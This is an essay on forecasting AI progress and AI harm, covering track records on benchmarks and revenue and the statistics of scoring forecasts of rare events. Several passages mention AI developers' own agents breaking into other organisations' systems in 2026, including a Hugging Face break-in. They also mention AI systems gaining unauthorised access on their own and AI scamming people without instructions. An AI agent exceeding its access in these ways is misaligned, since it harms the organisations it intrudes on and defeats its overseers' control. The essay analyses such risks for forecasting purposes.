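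In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with 18 months of results. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

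Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower trend before it. He also gave too little weight to how low scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

However, a comparison made in October is biased towards finding underestimates. The actual figure can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 as early as July, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until December. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. This bias matters when a forecast is close to the outcome, but it can't explain forecasts that were wrong by several years, such as the ones on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

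Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI's benchmark scores. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on these scores. Professional forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but a Google model reached about 50%. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 settled questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI and again found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores. However, the crowd had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and its forecasts showed no sign of bias across all the questions together.

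### A group that got benchmarks about right

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results a year later.

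| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
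| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but this is a small test because there were only five benchmarks and their scores rise together. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

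So forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark scores. These respondents followed AI closely and could see the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open. One respondent, who reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

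### Why the correction doesn't carry straight over to harm

If forecasters expect too little from AI, it is tempting to conclude that their estimates of AI harm are too low as well. Sometimes they will be, but a model that can do something dangerous does no harm until somebody deploys it, and then only if the safeguards fail. In Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society are three separate targets for forecasts. For a deliberate attack, the attacker's intent matters too. A rough breakdown is

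P(harm) = P(capability) × P(an attacker gets access, given the capability) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a harm at 0.6%, by multiplying a 30% chance that the capability exists by 20% and 10% for the other two conditions. If she learns that the capability already exists, her estimate should rise to 2%. But if she had started at 90% for the capability, the same news would raise her estimate only from 1.8% to 2%. The size of her correction should therefore depend on how much of her doubt was about capability.

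The other terms can also change in response. If the developer sees the danger and restricts the model so that an attacker's chance of access falls from 20% to 5%, the risk is 0.5%, lower than her first estimate even though the capability arrived early. Rapid progress could equally raise the risk by leaving companies too little time to build safeguards. For accidents, the formula leaves out the attacker and depends instead on how many agents companies run and what permissions they give them.

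LEAP's conditional forecasts allow a cleaner correction. Its experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress had a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 0.17%. If she raised that 10% to 50% because of the record on benchmarks, the risk would become 0.54%, about three times higher. She would have changed only her view of progress, which is what the settled questions are about, and would still be relying on the 0.08% and 1% estimates, which nobody has yet tested.

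The evidence on deployment is mixed. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, a crude measure of how much people use AI, in 2025. They seem to have done so again in 2026, when superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year but, according to Todd, the two companies passed $100 billion by July. More use means more opportunities for something to go wrong. But AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. There are hardly any scored forecasts of how well safeguards hold or how many people will try to misuse a model. The record doesn't show exactly how much to adjust forecasts of AI incidents, but it justifies raising them somewhat, especially where the forecaster's main reason for a low number was that AI would not be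 good enough.

### Settled questions about harm

The questions in AI Digest's survey that were most closely related to harm were about OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated its models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The persuasion question had no result because OpenAI dropped that category. The table lists the other three with three settled questions about AI incidents, one from RAND and two from Metaculus.

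| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Its autonomy rating rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| A state-backed AI cyberattack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country by mid-2026 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
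| An AI cyberattack causes more than $1 billion of infrastructure damage in a G20 country before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Reports emerge before 2025 that an AI system gained unauthorised access on its own | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The average score on the ratings was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Forecasters did worst on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model could reach "high" either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Because either was enough, a Yes was again easier to reach than it looked. Many respondents argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that truly novel threats were out of reach. But they underestimated how much a model could help a novice, as biologists and superforecasters also did in a separate study.

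All three ratings rose, but each is a company's assessment of what its own model can do, so the increases did not require anyone to have been hurt.

The near-perfect scores on the three incident questions are weak evidence of skill. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, the chance of three Nos was 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 90%. If the true risks were ten times as high (40%, 10% and 50%), the chance was still 27%. The results favour the crowd's numbers over numbers ten times as large by a factor of only about three. Because all three questions resolved No, the results provide no evidence that the crowd gives higher probabilities to incidents that happen than to those that don't.

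More settled questions about AI harm may exist. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has preserved 298 scored questions from its own site and two predecessors, Foretell and INFER, along with the crowd's forecasts throughout the time each question was open. The cyberattack question is the only one about AI harm found there so far, but nobody seems to have searched the whole archive for others, which would take little work.

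Other questions will settle later. CivAI's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026), a set of slides from June, reports that the Metaculus crowd gave a 99% chance that an AI system will scam someone without explicit instructions before 2030. If that happens, the forecast will score very well, but it will reveal little about the crowd's skill because almost everyone already expected it. The crowd also gave a 75% chance that an AI malfunction will cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. That forecast will be more informative because it could be much too high or much too low.

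Questions about the number of recorded incidents settle faster. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare the OECD's monitor would record from February to May 2026. The total for the same months had risen from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. At one point the site's forecasters gave a 93% chance that the 2026 total would be 105 or more. Asking several questions like this each year would soon build a track record, though it would partly reflect how well forecasters predict news coverage and duplicate entries in the monitor.

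### Did anyone forecast the 2026 intrusions?

Metaculus, AI Digest's surveys and RAND's archive contain no known forecasts from before July 2026 specifically about AI developers' own agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Forecasters' accuracy therefore can't be scored for this kind of incident, the most prominent in the summer of 2026.

The closest match is the broader Metaculus question on when any AI would gain unauthorised access to systems. Its 16 forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen before 8 April 2027. If the Hugging Face break-in meets the question's criteria, it happened before that date. That is mildly surprising, since even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see an event come this early one time in four. The error is in the same direction as the benchmark errors, but it is far too little evidence to establish a bias.

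Surveys run shortly before the break-in don't show whether anyone could have forecast it. LEAP asked about AI harm in the weeks before, but the intrusions fell below its severity threshold and so settled nothing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Digest's survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed national security specialists. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, that survey also closed before the loss-of-control incidents, which would probably have changed the answers. Repeating it now would show how far the incidents moved opinion, but testing whether anyone can forecast an intrusion requires questions written before the next one.

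## How many outcomes does it take to test a forecast of a rare event?

Three questions about AI harm that all resolved No are too few to tell us who forecasts such harm well. A short calculation shows that the number needed is surprisingly high, because nearly all the information comes from the few cases where the event happens.

### An event with a 1% chance

Suppose an organiser asks many independent questions about whether an AI agent will cause a certain kind of accident, each at a different company, and the true probability is 1% every time. Nobody would know that probability in real life, but assuming it here lets us see how well a score could reveal it.

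For someone who answers f on every question, the expected Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99 + (f − 0.01)².

| Forecast on every question | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 3% | 0.0103 |
| 10% | 0.0180 |

The correct answer does best, as it must under a proper scoring rule, but the person who always says 0% is only 0.0001 behind. That person also beats the one who says 3%, because the Brier score depends on the absolute distance from the truth, and 0% is one percentage point away while 3% is two. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that under the Brier score, a forecast of 0% scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

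A low Brier score alone does not show skill, because the expected score of a perfect forecast depends on the true probabilities, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains. All four scores here look excellent, including that of the person whose forecasts are ten times too high. Someone who forecast fair coin tosses perfectly would average 0.25, which is a far worse score.

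### Separating 1% from 3%

Consider the forecasters who say 1% and 3%. On a question where nothing happens, the 1% forecaster gains a lead of 0.0009 − 0.0001 = 0.0008. On a question where the accident happens, she falls behind by 0.9801 − 0.9409 = 0.0392. Her average lead per question is

0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004

An accident therefore swings the lead by 0.04. The outcome itself, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995, so the lead on one question has a standard deviation of 0.04 × 0.0995 = 0.00398. That is ten times the average lead. Over n questions the expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, when

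0.0004 × n = 2 × 0.00398 × √n

which gives n = 396, or about 400 questions.

The same steps work for the logarithmic score. The 1% forecaster gains ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204 on each quiet question and loses ln 3 = 1.0986 on each accident. Her average lead is 0.0092 with a standard deviation of 0.111, so n is about 580.

Even 400 questions don't guarantee a clear result. With that many, the 1% forecaster would finish ahead about 95% of the time, but her lead would reach two standard errors only about 60% of the time.

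For rarer events the numbers grow quickly. In the table below, the rival forecast is always three times the true probability.

| True probability | Rival forecast | Questions (Brier) | Questions (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 36 | 48 |
| 1% | 3% | 400 | 580 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4,000 | 5,900 |

Each row implies about the same number of events, roughly four under the Brier score and five or six under the logarithmic score. Baggio and Muzy make a similar point about storms in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*. They argue that N yes-or-no observations of an event with probability p are worth only about pN for estimating p. By that measure, 400 questions at 1% are worth four. The 2022 tournament had settled only 38 questions, on all subjects, by mid-2025.

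Seismologists also struggle to tell which forecast of a rare event is better, even with far more data. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts for a map divided into 10,000 cells. One gave each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave each cell a 0.033% chance. They counted a comparison as inconclusive if a confidence interval for the difference in scores included zero. When the true chance was 0.1%, the comparison was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the logarithmic score. When the true chance was 0.033%, it was inconclusive about 85% of the time with either score.

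### Both scores count events

It may seem odd that the logarithmic score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily, needs more questions here. When each forecaster gives one number throughout, however, the scores have nothing to work with except the number of events. If k events occur in n questions, the average lead is

lead = L₀ + (k/n) × (L₁ − L₀)

where L₀ is the lead gained on a quiet question and L₁ the lead (here negative) gained on an event. Nothing else about the outcomes enters the formula. The order of the events doesn't matter, and neither does which companies had them.

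The two scores differ only in their thresholds. The Brier score ranks the 1% forecaster higher if fewer than 2% of the questions had an event, since 2% is halfway between the two forecasts. The logarithmic score's threshold is about 1.8%. If the true rate is 1%, the Brier score's threshold is further from it, so chance is less likely to push the count across. If the true rate is 3%, the logarithmic score's threshold is further away, and that score needs about 840 questions while the Brier score needs about 1,160.

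A cleverer scoring rule wouldn't help much. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson about tests that decide between two fully specified probability forecasts. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one most likely to detect that the alternative forecast is true uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecast gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores.

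When a forecaster gives different probabilities to different questions, the scores can also show whether events happened mostly on the questions with higher forecasts. But with only four events, that could easily happen by luck.

### The dispute between 0.4% and 3%

The likelihood ratio applies to the field's best-known disagreement, over the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In 2022 the median superforecaster put that chance at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

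Suppose 2100 arrives and humanity has survived. The 0.4% forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.996, and the 3% forecast gave it 0.97. The likelihood ratio is

0.996 / 0.97 = 1.027

so survival favours the lower figure by 1.027 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two figures equally credible should end up giving the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right. The blog Astral Codex Ten made the same point in 2023.

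Evidence from independent periods multiplies. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 0.4%, the number of quiet periods would have to be

ln 20 / ln 1.027 ≈ 113

With the unrounded ratio, the test would take nearly 9,000 years, because each period lasts 78 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. Splitting each period into single years would not shorten the test, because each forecast implies the same chance of surviving all 78 years whether someone checks once a year or once at the end.

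One event would be much more informative. It would favour the 3% forecast over the 0.4% forecast by 0.03/0.004, or 7.5 to 1, which would cancel the evidence from about 76 quiet periods. This doesn't help test forecasts of extinction, because hardly anyone would be left to score them. If the same two forecasts were for a smaller disaster, a reader who began undecided would become 88% confident in the higher figure after one event, with about a one in eight chance remaining that the lower figure was right.

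The likelihood ratio also compares only the two forecasts used to calculate it. The 113 quiet periods that count so heavily against 3% would favour 0.01% over 0.4% by only about 1.6 to 1. They could show that the experts' forecast was too high without showing that the superforecasters' forecast was high enough.

### When nothing has happened yet

People often want an estimate without a rival forecast to test. Suppose an event has not occurred in n independent trials. If its probability is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a quiet run at least 5% of the time satisfies

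(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without an event, the probability could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.4% would take 750 trials without an event.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and states that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless. Researchers who want a different confidence level can replace the 3 using a formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

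For AI incidents, the bounds are often too loose to be useful. If the last section's three incident questions had shared one probability, the 95% upper bound on it after three Nos would be 63%. That figure comes from the exact equation, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials and would give 3/3, or 100%. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would put the upper bound on the annual risk at 26%, and nearly everyone in the debate already accepts that the risk is lower than that.

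Developers can collect far more trials by counting agents' tasks instead of years. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without breaking into anything, its rate of break-ins is probably below 3 in 10,000 tasks. But that limit still allows for about 300 break-ins if customers give the agent a million tasks. The limit also applies only if the tested tasks resemble the ones customers will set.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches only half of all break-ins. The chance of seeing none is then (1 − p/2)ⁿ, and the ceiling doubles to 6/n. A developer can't calculate this ceiling without knowing its detection rate.

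The ceiling also shouldn't be read as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that companies learned of only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 patients had a mild rash or a fatal reaction, the ceiling is 1% for both, whatever their real frequencies. Similarly, a company that saw no failures in 100 tests of its model can't rule out a 3% failure rate, but it hasn't found evidence of one either.

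Even a long record can mislead. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the geophysicist Jeffrey Love describes the magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921, which disrupted telegraph services. Each appears to be a once-in-500-years storm, yet they came 62 years apart. That gap is consistent with the estimate, because at that rate the chance of at least one more storm in the 163 years after the first is 28%. The chance of two or more storms in 163 years is only about 4%, but that figure is misleading here because the 1859 storm determined when the count began. Love adds that some phenomena change over long periods, which breaks the assumption that every year is a comparable trial. AI changes much faster than the Sun, so years without incidents from older models don't set a firm upper limit on the risk from new ones.

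### Questions that share a cause

The calculations so far assume independent questions. AI incidents often share causes, because many companies use the same few models. If every pair among n questions has the same correlation ρ, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information, is

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about nine.

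For rare events, even a correlation of 0.1 is strong. Suppose 100 companies run agents built on one model, and attackers have a 1 in 11 chance of finding a serious flaw in that model this year. If they find one, each company has an independent 11% chance of a break-in. If they don't, no company has a break-in. Each company's overall risk is 1/11 of 11%, or 1%, and the correlation between any two companies is about 0.1. Someone who learns that one company has had a break-in should raise the estimate for every other company from 1% to 11%.

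With 100 independent companies, the chance of a year without any break-ins would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With the shared flaw, it is 91%. In most years, then, there would be no break-ins and the forecaster who said 1% would look too pessimistic. About one year in 11, there would be about 11 break-ins at once and she would look complacent. Her forecast was right, but the 100 outcomes depended mostly on whether attackers found one flaw. The rule of three fails for the same reason, so a year without break-ins would not justify a ceiling of 3%.

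Asking more questions hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows. When the correlation is 0.1, that limit is ten, so no number of questions about these companies in one year could match the 400 independent questions needed to tell 1% from 3%. To reach an effective sample size of 400 with equally correlated questions, an organiser would need a correlation below 0.0025.

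Questions with overlapping deadlines are also correlated. If an organiser asks every month whether an intrusion will happen in the next six months, one intrusion can make six questions resolve Yes. Lerch and colleagues describe tests that allow for this by measuring how strongly the differences in scores on nearby dates are correlated and widening the standard error to match. This works for forecasts of daily weather or quarterly inflation, but a record with only one or two events has too little data to measure the correlation.

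### How the wrong forecaster wins

Organisers often use past scores to choose which forecasters to trust, but those scores can mislead them when events are rare. In a contest of 50 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1%, there is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the events happens. A forecaster who always said 0% would then have a perfect score and rank first under either scoring rule.

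The accurate forecaster does badly in other cases too. Suppose four people say 0%, 1%, 2% and 3% on every question.

| Events in 50 questions | Chance | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | The person who said 0% |
| One | 30.6% | The person who said 2% |
| Two or more | 8.9% | The person who said 3% |

The person who said 1% gave the correct probability for every question but can never win, because the winner is whoever is nearest the observed share of questions that resolve Yes. With 50 questions, that share can be 0%, 2%, 4% and so on, but not 1%.

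Something similar happens with ordinary questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers, so their scores were nearly identical too. Less accurate contestants scored worse on average, but their answers varied more, and among so many people a few happened to err towards the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, better forecasters became more likely to win. He also assumed that people's errors are independent, but real forecasters tend to err in the same direction, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

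When an event does occur, the person who always said 0% does very differently on the two scores. These are the average scores over the 50 questions.

| Forecast | Brier, no events | Brier, one event | Logarithmic, no events | Logarithmic, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | Minus infinity |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0197 | −0.010 | −0.102 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0197 | −0.030 | −0.100 |

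Under the Brier score, the person who called the event impossible is only 0.0003 behind the others, and 150 more questions without an event would bring that person level with the 1% forecaster. The 1% forecaster would need about 1,600 questions to expect a lead of two standard errors. Under the logarithmic score, one event is enough to put the person who called it impossible permanently behind.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that this disqualifies the Brier score. In one of his examples, an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and two forecasters put it at 0 and 1 in 400. The forecast of 0 gets the better Brier score on average, although it is proved wrong the first time the event happens, while 1 in 400 is a reasonable estimate of a small probability. He would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, such as the logarithmic score. Serafini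 and colleagues are less strict and would choose a score according to how much harm overconfidence would do. They suggest that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a forecast is used to decide whether to sound an alarm. The same reasoning supports using it for severe AI incidents, where a forecast of zero could lead a company to drop a safeguard.

The logarithmic score has a practical problem because people do enter 0% and 100%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) finds that such answers are not uncommon on Good Judgment Open, and that it is hard to justify any one way of adjusting them. The person in the table averages −0.139 after one event if the organiser treats 0% as 0.1%, but −0.276 if the organiser treats it as 0.0001%. The organiser should therefore announce the lowest permitted forecast before the contest begins.

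*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* also describes a common way to compare people who answered different questions. It subtracts the average Brier score on each question from each person's score and divides by the standard deviation, so that nobody gains by choosing easy questions. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but with rare events it can reward people for ruling the event out. Suppose three people answer 0%, 1% and 3%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001, but dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences count about as much as the differences on a question where the event happened. The adjusted scores are then −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41, where lower is better. Over many such questions, the person who always says 0% would rank ahead of the person who always says 1% unless the event happened on more than 23% of them. The adjustment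 makes a proper scoring rule improper, and an organiser who used it to pick a panel on AI disasters would select people who dismiss them.

### Scoring only the disasters

The opposite mistake is to judge forecasts only after a disaster. In the invented set of 1% risks, someone who always said 100% would have a perfect Brier score of 0 on the questions where the accident happened, and the accurate forecaster would score 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Over all the questions, the person who always said 100% would average 0.99 and the accurate forecaster 0.0099.

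Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes, which could represent standardised wind speeds, each with a predictable part and a random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another knew only the long-run average, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction. The table gives their mean squared errors.

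| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scored ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but better on the extreme cases. The result was the same when the forecasters gave full probability distributions. When most of the variation was predictable, however, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme cases. Judging forecasters only on extreme cases is therefore most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict, as AI disasters surely are.

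*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If managers check the sales forecast only on such days, it will always appear too low, even if it is well calibrated over the year. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate, since nobody checks the forecast on days when nothing goes wrong.

An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. According to Serafini and colleagues, seismologists' estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near the city in the days beforehand was around 0.1%. The earthquake alone can't show that this estimate was wrong, because a strong earthquake should follow about one in a thousand such forecasts if they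 are accurate. To test the estimate, seismologists also have to check what happened after the other 999.

The same applies to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Anyone who had given such an event a 90% chance would now look prescient, but a fair judgment would also depend on what else that person had given 90%. Incident databases make the mistake easy because they list only cases where something went wrong. A researcher who tested forecasters on a sample of entries from the AI Incident Database would give the best scores to whoever gave the highest probabilities. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, a researcher could collect every event to which a forecaster gave at least a 10% chance and count how many happened.

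Organisers who care mostly about disasters may want to give them extra weight. Multiplying the score by a larger number when a disaster occurs makes the rule improper and again rewards exaggeration. Statisticians have designed weighted scores that avoid this, and in the simulation the perfect forecaster returned to first place under them. These scores change which errors matter most, but they don't add data on disasters. When Lerch and colleagues compared how well scores tell a correct forecast from a flawed one, the ordinary logarithmic score generally did as well as the weighted scores or better.

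Good results on ordinary outcomes don't show that a model forecasts rare ones well either. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of statistical model on British wind speeds. To pass their test for extreme winds, a model had to predict correctly how often speeds would exceed a high threshold and how they would be spread above it. All three kinds failed, and the more flexible ones did no better. Training the models to do well on extremes improved their forecasts of extreme winds but worsened their forecasts of everyday wind.

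A forecaster of AI incidents could make the same two errors, misjudging how often an accident kills 50 people or how many of those accidents go on to kill thousands. Meteorologists can check for both because they have years of measurements from many weather stations, including plenty taken in gales.

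## What can be learned when the event itself almost never happens?

Forecasters of AI disasters have no long record of past disasters to learn from. They can instead study smaller incidents, forecasting questions that resolve sooner, other people's forecasts, or tests of the AI models. Each substitute requires an assumption about how it relates to the disaster, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Precursors and a changing rate

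A precursor event is a milder or earlier event that tends to come before a serious incident and happens often enough to count. For example, an AI agent's harmless break-in might be a precursor of one that shuts down a hospital.

To use such counts, a forecaster needs a way to revise a rate as evidence arrives. A common method starts from a Gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about how often something happens. It has a shape a and a weight b, here measured in years, and its mean is a/b. After k events in t years, the mean becomes

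(a + k) / (b + t)

For a hypothetical type of incident with a = 0.5 and b = 5, the forecaster starts at 0.1 incidents a year, as if she had seen half an incident in five years. A year with no incidents lowers her estimate to 0.5/6, or about 0.083. One incident in that year would raise it to 1.5/6, or 0.25.

Someone else could start at 0.1 but with a shape of 5 and a weight of 50 years. A quiet year would lower that estimate only to 0.098, and one incident would raise it only to 0.118. An organiser who collects just the 0.1 can't tell these two people apart, so it helps to ask forecasters how much one incident would change their estimate. The formula also assumes the true rate stays constant. If companies double the work they give agents every year, it is better to measure b and t in tasks than in years.

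Precursors allow faster updates. If serious incidents grow out of milder ones, then

rate of serious incidents = rate of precursors × share that turn serious

Suppose agents break into outside systems 30 times a year and 1 in 300 break-ins does serious damage. The expected rate is then 0.1 serious incidents a year. If break-ins double to 60 a year, the forecaster can double her estimate to 0.2 without waiting for a serious incident.

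But she needs evidence for the 1 in 300. After 30 break-ins with no serious damage, the share that cause serious damage could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, which would mean three serious break-ins a year. She would get the same upper limit just from knowing that a year had passed without one, so counting the precursors has taught her nothing more about how high the risk is. The count does help her see changes in the risk, provided the share stays constant. A developer that blocks clumsy break-ins but not skilled ones could halve the number of precursors without making serious damage any less likely. Better monitoring or reporting could also raise the count with no change in the risk.

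### Extrapolating up a severity ladder

A severity ladder counts incidents above several thresholds, such as losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. The forecaster then extends the pattern to thresholds that no incident has reached. The usual assumption is a power law, in which every tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the number of incidents by the same proportion:

rate above x = rate above x₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α)

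The number α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large losses. Suppose 20 AI incidents a year cause losses above $1 million.

| Loss above | Incidents a year if α = 0.5 | Incidents a year if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 20 |
| $10 million | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| $100 million | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| $10 billion | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| $100 billion | 0.063 | 0.0063 |

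A $100 billion loss happens about once in 16 years with the first exponent and once in 158 years with the second. The chance of at least one in a decade is 47% with the first and 6% with the second. Yet at $10 million, the two columns differ by only about two incidents a year, which could easily be due to luck.

More data narrow the estimate slowly, because the standard error of an estimated exponent α is about α/√n, where n is the number of incidents. Collecting 100 incidents would take five years, and if they gave an estimate of 0.6, the 95% range for α would still be 0.48 to 0.72. The corresponding rate of incidents above $100 billion would range from 0.08 down to 0.005 a year, a factor of 16.

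Even that range depends on one power law holding from $1 million to $100 billion. It may not hold, because large losses can have different causes from small ones. If most million-dollar losses come from fraud and faulty customer-service agents, they are weak evidence about the chance that an AI system brings down a country's payment network. A limit on damage could also make the largest losses rarer than the power law predicts. Ladders are most convincing where the same kind of failure can plausibly cause either small or very large losses, such as a flaw in a model that many companies use.

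### The size of the loss

In a 2013 paper, Philip Tetlock and Nassim Taleb argued that yes-or-no questions are a poor match for most real risks. A bet on whether losses will exceed $100 billion pays the same whether they reach $101 billion or $1 trillion, but a government or insurer has to bear the actual loss. Someone can be good at forecasting whether an event will happen and still have no idea how much damage it would do. Their objection is strongest when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are relatively likely.

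The ladder shows how much a single threshold can hide. With x₀ = $1 million, 20 incidents a year and any loss above a limit H counted as H, the expected loss per year is

20 × x₀ × [1 + ((H/x₀)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

| Limit on one loss | Expected annual loss if α = 0.5 | Expected annual loss if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $4.2 billion |

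Raising the limit to $1 trillion roughly triples the expected loss in the heavier-tailed case, but doesn't change the probability of passing $100 billion. A forecaster could estimate that probability correctly and still miss about two thirds of the expected loss. With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the damage.

Asking about several loss thresholds answers much of the objection. An organiser who has probabilities for losses above $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion can work out roughly how much expected loss lies between each threshold and the next. But losses above the highest threshold have no upper limit, and if the distribution has a heavy tail, much of the expected loss may lie there. Forecasters also have the least evidence about the highest thresholds. The objection is weaker for a risk such as extinction, because there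 is only one size of loss.

### Finding questions that settle sooner

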